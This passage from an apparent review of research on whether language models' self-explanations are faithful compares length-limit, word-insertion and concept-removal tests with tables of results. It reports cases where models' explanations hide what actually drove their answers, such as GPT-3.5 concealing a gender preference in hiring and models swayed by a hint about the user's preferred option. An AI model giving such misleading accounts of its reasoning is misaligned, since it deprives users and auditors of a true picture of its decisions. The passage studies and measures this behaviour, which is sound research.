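| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.8% | 85.7% | 82.1% | 78.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.8% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 75.8% |
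| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 86.2% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.2% | 83.1% | 78.4% | 74.8% |
| Command R | 85.0% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 66.1% |

Zahedzadeh and Bahrak find that accuracy declines gradually as the length limit tightens, and more steeply in Persian than in English. They identify no single length at which the decline starts. At the 90% limit in English, accuracy was still above 84% with explanations from DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, but below 75% with those from Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.1. At that limit, explanations from the last two models were only slightly more useful than no explanation.

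The accuracy figures are easier to trust than the sufficiency figures. In Persian, explanations from two of the seven models appear to make sufficiency worse than having no explanation, even though they raise accuracy by more than 20 points. The problem is probably the baseline. A model that is right 47.9% of the time can give the correct option an average probability of at most 73.9%, and only if it is certain whenever it is right and splits its probability evenly between the correct option and one other whenever it is wrong. The reported 72.8% is implausibly close to that limit.

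### Why recovering the answer is not enough

The small model in this test can use an explanation that had nothing to do with how the first model reached its answer. If the first model had memorized the answer and then written a correct scientific justification, the explanation would score well. An explanation that faithfully described how the first model made a mistake would score badly, because only the correct option earns credit.

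An explanation can also give the answer away. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak masked option letters and exact copies of the options, but their masking misses paraphrases. If the right option is "evaporation", the words "boil off the water" identify it. Such paraphrases may be why some very short explanations stayed useful.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from earlier research. GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations gave gender as a reason. One favoured a candidate for her problem-solving skills, and a reader could easily have inferred the choice from it, but only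 changing the input revealed the influence of gender.

### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on 62 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. They kept the 5% of insertions that sounded most natural and tested 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets.

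An older score, the Counterfactual Test, is the share of answer-changing words that the model's explanation mentions. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in its explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore use the phi-CCT, which is the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The phi-CCT requires only the model's text, and it accounted for 92% of the variation in an earlier correlation score that needs the model's probabilities.

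Suppose 100 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer:

| Explanations | Mention words that changed the answer | Mention words that did not | Counterfactual Test | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Short | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The long explanations score twice as high as the short ones on the older test, but they also mention four times as many irrelevant words. Both kinds score equally on the phi-CCT.

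Larger models scored higher on these tests. Training models to follow instructions had no consistent effect. Models with this training gave explanations that scored higher than those of models without it on one dataset of commonsense questions, but lower on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Siegel and colleagues attribute much of the difference to length, because models without instruction training copied the length of the human-written examples in their prompts. The test is limited because it counts any appearance of the word as a mention, even if the explanation doesn't treat it as a reason.

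### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Luo and colleagues use a model's explanation of its answer to decide which parts of the question to keep. After the model answers and explains, a second model lists the concepts in the question and deletes those that the explanation doesn't identify as influencing the answer. The first model then answers the shortened question in a fresh conversation, and that answer replaces the original.

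They tested this on BBQ, a benchmark of questions designed to bring out social bias. In one item, two women sit on a conference panel, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and the question is who knew her material. The score is the correlation between how much changing a concept changes the answers and how often the explanations credit it. The comparison covers 100 questions, with 30 answers to each version. One of the other methods has the model break the question into sub-questions and answer them separately:

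| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to cite the real factors | Sub-questions | Removal | Removal and sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.663 | 0.717 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

Removal helped Gemma most and did almost nothing for Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations credited different concepts each time it answered the same question. Even Gemma's improvement is uncertain, because the 90% intervals before (0.38 to 0.83) and after (0.56 to 1.06) overlap, and the second extends beyond 1, the highest value a correlation can have. For Qwen3.5-27B, the number of concepts that influenced answers but were not credited fell from 12 to 6. Qwen3.5-27B was also the second model in every test and identified the concepts for the score, so the method and its evaluation may share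 mistakes.

The gains were much larger when Luo and colleagues added a hint, such as a remark that the user likes option B, after a factual question. On questions where the hint had changed the answer, the correlation rose from 0.274 to 0.873 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.335 to 0.924 for Gemma. This is an easier case, because deleting the hint restores the original question exactly.

A deleted concept can't directly influence the final answer, but it can do so indirectly by affecting which concepts the first explanation credits. This is a form of encoding, although Luo and colleagues argue that a deleted concept can't influence the answer. In the nursing example, one explanation gave the woman's skills as the reason for preferring her, and after the swap another gave the woman's age and experience. If the method kept only skills in the first case and only age in the second, the preference for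 women could persist without any mention of gender. The effect would probably be small in this example, since the explanations mentioned age in 62% of trials before the swap and 72% after it.

The final answer may also differ from the original, in which case the method has replaced the decision without explaining it. An auditor can test an explanation by deleting everything it leaves out. If this reliably changes the answer, the concepts in the explanation were not sufficient for the original decision.
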